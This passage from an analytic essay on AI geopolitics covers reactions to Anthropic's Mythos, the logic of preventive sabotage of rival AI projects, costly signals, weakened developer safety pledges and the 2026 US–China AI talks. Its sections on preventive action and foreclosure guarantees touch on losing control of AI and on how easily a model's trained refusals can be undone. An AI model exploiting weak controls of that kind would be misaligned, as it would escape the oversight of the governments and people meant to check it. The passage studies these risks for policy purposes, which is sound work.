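Little of this looks like balancing against American power. Britain's spending on chips and the Commission's talk of sovereignty come closest, but both began before the cut-off. Balancing would require a government to build a serious alternative or join others in building one, as Kutyniok proposed.

However, this is weaker evidence against Waltz than it seems. If Geiping and Röttger are right, the Europeans could not match Mythos soon even if they wanted to. A government that cannot balance will put up with a strong developer whether or not it trusts the developer's home state, so we can infer little from its acceptance about whether it was considering the developer's strength or the home state's intentions. Rich countries that had the chips, power and engineers but still chose to depend on the United States would be a better test of Walt's theory.

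The wish to insure against dependence best explains India's response. India asked for reliable access, kept substitutes in use and gave Mythos only small amounts of data when it arrived. Japan and the EU took the more limited precaution of using models from two companies. Japan's largest banks had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by the end of May, a few days before they got Mythos (Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*). A second American supplier helps if Anthropic refuses a customer or has a technical failure, but not if the US government cuts off foreigners from both companies.

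Bandwagoning describes Japan's response less well than its gratitude might suggest, because the Japanese government feared hackers, not the United States, which was already its ally. Japan still benefited from being on good terms with Washington. Hisashi Matsumoto, Japan's cybersecurity minister, described the countries that received Mythos as "like-minded", and Amodei had said he was interested in offering the model to governments allied with the United States. Japan was probably seeking the benefits of its existing alliance.

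India, which has no such alliance, is more like Walt's weak state, which needs a stronger partner to prove its goodwill by giving something up. The American assurance to India seems to have been cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make without sacrifice whether or not it is true. Röttger's plan is meant to solve this problem for Europe. If contracts guaranteed access, and European governments could hurt American trade in response to a breach, another cut-off would be expensive for Washington.

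Ordinary industrial policy explains much of the rest. Britain would want a chip industry even if every American model were permanently available, and Australia wants datacentre investment. Australia has still refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from its copyright law, and told them to negotiate licences with the owners of the material they train on. Australia could lose some of that investment by refusing, so the refusal is better evidence of what the government will insist on than Albanese's promised penalties, which Parliament has not yet voted on.

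## Can a developer or its government reassure rivals by stating its aims?

A government that fears a foreign lead in AI could sabotage or attack the leading project before seeing how the leader uses its advantage. Scholars call this preventive action. A leader that wants to avoid it has good reason to say that its aims are peaceful, whether or not they are.

### When would a rival act first?

A simple rule with invented numbers shows what a promise would have to change. Suppose a government values staying safe at V and being dominated at L. Acting now would leave it with A, after it has counted the damage and the risk of retaliation. It thinks the leader has a chance p of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and, having gained it, a chance m of exploiting it. If the government waits, it ends up dominated with probability p × m and safe otherwise:

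value of waiting = V − p × m × (V − L)

Acting is better than waiting when

p × m > (V − A) / (V − L)

If V is 100 and L is 0, a war that leaves the government with 40 makes sense only if p × m is above 0.6. Sabotage that leaves it with 80 makes sense if p × m is above 0.2.

| Chance of a decisive advantage (p) | Chance the leader exploits it (m) | p × m | Does sabotage pay? | Does war pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
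| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | No | No |

The product resembles Singer's formula, with p standing for capability and m for intent. In the first row, the rival government doubts that the leader will get far enough ahead, so it waits even though it expects the worst of the leader, and no promise would affect its decision. In the last two rows, the leader is very likely to gain the advantage, so the rival's decision depends on whether it believes the leader would hold back.

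Sabotage can also fail. If an attempt means a loss of 20 for the rival and works only half the time, it is worthwhile only when p × m is above 0.4. The leader might also lose control of its system, which would harm the rival whatever the leader wanted. Suppose that p is 0.9, that the leader has a one-in-four chance of losing control, and that this would be as bad for the rival as domination. Even if the rival completely believed the leader's promises, so that m was zero, the danger would be 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225, and sabotage that involved only a small loss would still be worthwhile.

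### How likely is sabotage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to respond to any aggressive bid for dominance in AI with sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position. A rival could use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a datacentre. Their argument depends little on the leader's aims because, they reason, a leader that loses control of its AI endangers every state, and one that keeps control threatens its rivals' survival. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear which acts would bring which response, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

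Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so the precedents are better evidence that people consider preventive action than that governments carry it out. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

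In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this conclusion. The rivals might not realise what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely given its size. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case the United States could not count on winning.

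This criticism applies only to people who accept the two assumptions, and Katzke and Futerman don't claim the assumptions are true. If superintelligence improved military power gradually, other states could keep up and would have less reason to attack.

They also see developers' words as a cause of fear, arguing that Amodei's hope for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry. Rivals have better grounds to believe a threatening statement than a reassuring one, because any leader can gain by promising peace, but a peaceful leader has little to gain abroad by announcing a desire for lasting superiority. A threatening statement is still imperfect evidence, since developers may be speaking mainly to an audience at home.

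Other researchers doubt that preventive war is likely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme of this debate and Burdette and colleagues, of the RAND Corporation, at the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons for doubt:

- Officials who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction.
- Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme.
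- The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

In the rule above, the first reason lowers p, the second makes sabotage less worthwhile, and the third lowers A. But according to the paper, a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The paper adds that a race could make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because a large share of advanced chips comes from there.

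The two camps are partly discussing different acts, sabotage and war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage, the sceptics don't expect war, and both could be right if p × m were 0.3. But they disagree about whether sabotage would work. Patell and Guest suggest that hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has broken into American infrastructure, may already be able to cut the power to important military datacentres. That would give Beijing a means of sabotage, though it doesn't show that Beijing intends to use it on an AI project.

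### When would a believable promise help?

A promise would not always change a rival's behaviour, even if everyone believed it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control, and how uncertain they are about what building superintelligence would take. Racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The model produces four situations, and the last column of the table below adds what each implies for promises.

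| Situation | What the states do | Would a believable promise to pause help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe harmony | Both pause, because they fear catastrophe more than defeat | It isn't needed |
| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect ruin | No, since each would race even if the other paused |
| Trust | Both prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to pause | Yes |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it | No, since the leader's pause is the weaker state's opportunity |

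Katzke and Futerman think the real contest is a trust dilemma, the same game as Jervis's Stag Hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this is true only for some values of the variables. Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety could then decide who wins. A close race therefore encourages recklessness, while a large lead gives the weaker state a motive for sabotage. The model leaves out sabotage, so it can't show which danger is greater.

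Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, which makes a pause more plausible. They cite opinion polls and a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories. Neither is good evidence of what the American and Chinese leaders believe, and their beliefs would decide whether either state paused. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

### Paying for a promise

A state can easily declare aims it does not hold, so scholars of diplomacy look for costly signals, acts that show a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not accept the losses involved. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could use such signals to demonstrate restraint, meaning a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if powerful AI made doing so easy. They sort the signals by when the losses occur and whether the state's later conduct affects them.

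| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Does later conduct affect it? | Example for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a state that breaks its promise pays | A president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty when using powerful AI |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The government pays for research on making models obey a rule about sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, perhaps repeatedly | No | It commits itself to funding that research every year |
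| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, good conduct recovers some of it | It keeps chips in a country that could seize them if it attacked anyone |

Patell and Guest show that, in their model, even a large sunk cost does not help a rival tell a restrained leader from an aggressive one. Suppose a preventive attack would cost the leader 60, and an aggressive leader would gain 200 by dominating its rival. A restrained leader would pay up to 60 to avoid the attack. An aggressive leader would pay up to 260, because it would both avoid the attack and keep its chance to dominate, so it could match any payment a restrained leader would make. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

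Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, which is 200 in this example. Even an aggressive leader would then do better to keep its word, so a rival that can see the penalty can feel safer without knowing what kind of leader it faces. This partly answers Rosato's claim that governments cannot know one another's intentions.

In the basic version of the model, no promise can distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one, because both would make it. A promise can distinguish them only if an aggressive leader is so afraid of being overtaken that it would refuse to make the promise and fight at once rather than hold an advantage it can't use.

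### Why a growing lead weakens a promise

A penalty that looks large today may look small to a state that has gained a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a leader that could dominate them would not need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited from it. Economic growth could also make a financial penalty less significant. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5 per cent of national income today would be worth only half a per cent.

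Keeping the chips abroad would solve part of this problem. The United States could still use them remotely, so it would not need to set a date for their return, after which it would be free to attack. But the more powerful it became, the more easily it could retake them by force. The host country would have to notice such an attack in time to destroy the chips.

Intentions can also change after a state has signalled them, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once they are able to get it. For example, a foreign government that had relied on Joe Biden's stated aims for AI would have had to reassess US aims when Trump took office.

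A promise may not need to be fully convincing, though, because a rival will probably be unsure about several things. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that Washington would use it to destroy other states' independence. If it thinks each has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, which is too low to justify even sabotage. If each estimate rises to 0.8, the combined probability is 0.51. Reassurance that lowered only the last estimate to 0.3 would reduce the combined probability to 0.19, just below the threshold for sabotage.

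Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures for this reason. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week, a definition that would probably exclude an AI-run attack that ended in an afternoon.

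Some reassurances could make a rival more afraid. If the Pentagon announced special rules for secret weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were coming. Suppose the announcement lowered m from 0.6 to 0.4 but raised p from 0.3 to 0.6. The danger would rise from 0.18 to 0.24, and sabotage would become worthwhile.

### Giving up the ability to attack

A leader could instead make itself unable to exploit its advantage, even if its aims later changed. Patell and Guest call such a measure a foreclosure guarantee. A developer might remove a model's ability to design certain weapons, or train it to refuse such requests even from the developer's own government. This is the reverse of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, since a refusal built into Claude that would worry American generals might reassure Chinese ones for the same reason.

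Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds its weights can cheaply undo the training. The model might also help build a successor that does not refuse, or contribute to ordinary research that produces a weapon. The rival would have to check that the known models were safe and that no dangerous model was running in a hidden datacentre.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about checking. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, conditions under which past inspection systems have worked. Anthropic's 2026 releases of Mythos and the commercial Fable 5 suggest otherwise, because the two were essentially the same model and an inspector could not have banned one without also banning the other.

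States could reassure rivals by building technical limits on aggression into their weapons. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which can fire only in response to an attack. Each side would have to believe that the other could not trigger its own shield by faking an attack. A weapon that switched itself off on entering a rival's territory would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its location.

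Limits might also be built into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to AI chips, which could prove how owners had used the chips or block forbidden uses. Rivals would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and expect wary governments to want a jointly designed processor. If they could not work together, each side could supply one of two processors that had to agree before the chip would run.

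The inspectors would also have to examine the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in every thousand thoroughly. Somebody who slipped 1,000 altered devices into production would then face this chance of detection:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

To raise it to 95 per cent, inspectors would need to test about three devices in every thousand. The United States and China are currently far from this kind of cooperation. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, so they would hardly accept an American security processor on trust.

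### Pledges that changed in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Within about two months, OpenAI released new principles that omitted its earlier promise to step aside for a safer rival.

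Both promises had bound the companies only loosely. Anthropic could change its promise by publishing a new policy, and it mainly risked its reputation by doing so. Under the new condition, whether Anthropic pauses also depends on its competitors. It is more likely to pause when it is comfortably ahead than when the race is close, which is when Roussel and colleagues expect the most reckless behaviour. A Chinese official who fully believed the new policy would learn from it that a Chinese developer could make an Anthropic pause less likely by catching up.

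But Anthropic's old promise concerned dangerous models and was never addressed to foreign governments. It was relevant to whether Anthropic might release such a model or lose control of it, but had little to do with how the US government might use a model that worked.

Anthropic weakened its promise without releasing a much stronger model the same day, so the change could in principle show whether other governments respond to declared intentions. But Anthropic announced Mythos only six weeks later, and Chinese officials' reported alarm in July was about what Mythos could do. If the weaker promise added to that alarm, the effect is too small or too obscured to detect.

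In September the leading American developers began to talk about slowing down. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

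The evaluators are the most credible part of this. A rival would value them more for what they might report than for what they cost the companies. But Beijing would have to trust them, and it would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

A call to slow down is also easy to misread when it comes from a company that is ahead. If everyone slowed equally, the American companies would keep their lead, and a suspicious reader who remembers Amodei's plan for an entente could see his proposal as a way to preserve it. He may sincerely fear both losing control of AI and losing to China, but a foreign government can't tell from his words alone which danger he would put first.

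Other powerful Americans stated different aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, writing in August about the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". When a company and its government disagree, a foreign government has good reason to give more weight to the government, because it commands the armed forces and showed in June that it could shut down a developer's best models in an evening.

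### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Later in September the two governments agreed to discuss AI regularly and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't limit the talks to superhuman systems.

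According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text did not use it. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position. Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control. Both men could support an exchange of views without agreeing on what either country should stop doing.

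An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it would not narrow the American lead. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views on when the two sides might use it. Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be one country's AI agent breaking into the other's websites. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that both leaders should quickly hear of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

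A warning would be more convincing if it came with evidence that was hard to fake. Suppose a Chinese hospital's computers fail, and officials think an American accident and an American attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a prompt warning after 80 per cent of accidents and a false one to cover up 40 per cent of attacks. A warning would then reduce the estimated chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. If it included computer records that could be faked in only 5 per cent of attacks, the estimate would fall to about 6 per cent. But those records might reveal how an American model works, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

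Triolo also says each government would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident a company hasn't reported, and OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare breach.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

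Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use it, but the wording was loose. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The narrower version would leave smaller operations to machines. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was more general, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

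The understanding might reduce the risk of a war that neither leader had chosen. It doesn't address the fear behind preventive action, because a human could still order an attack. The reported terms also included no way to check compliance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that some nuclear powers might not keep even a narrower promise not to let AI decide on nuclear launches, since a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive.

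It is unclear whether the dialogue held a session in November apart from the leaders' meeting. Neither government seems to have changed its AI policy in return for the talks. The Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the summit. Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week unless the two sides found a solution. The Chinese account of the meeting nevertheless promised more cooperation on AI.

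This is weak evidence about whether talks help, because they had barely begun. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and is therefore less interested in limits.

Beijing may also trust Trump more than it trusts his government. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, says that Chinese officials attribute the latest chip controls to divisions within the administration and want to protect their relationship with the president. Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft the controls, sat beside him.
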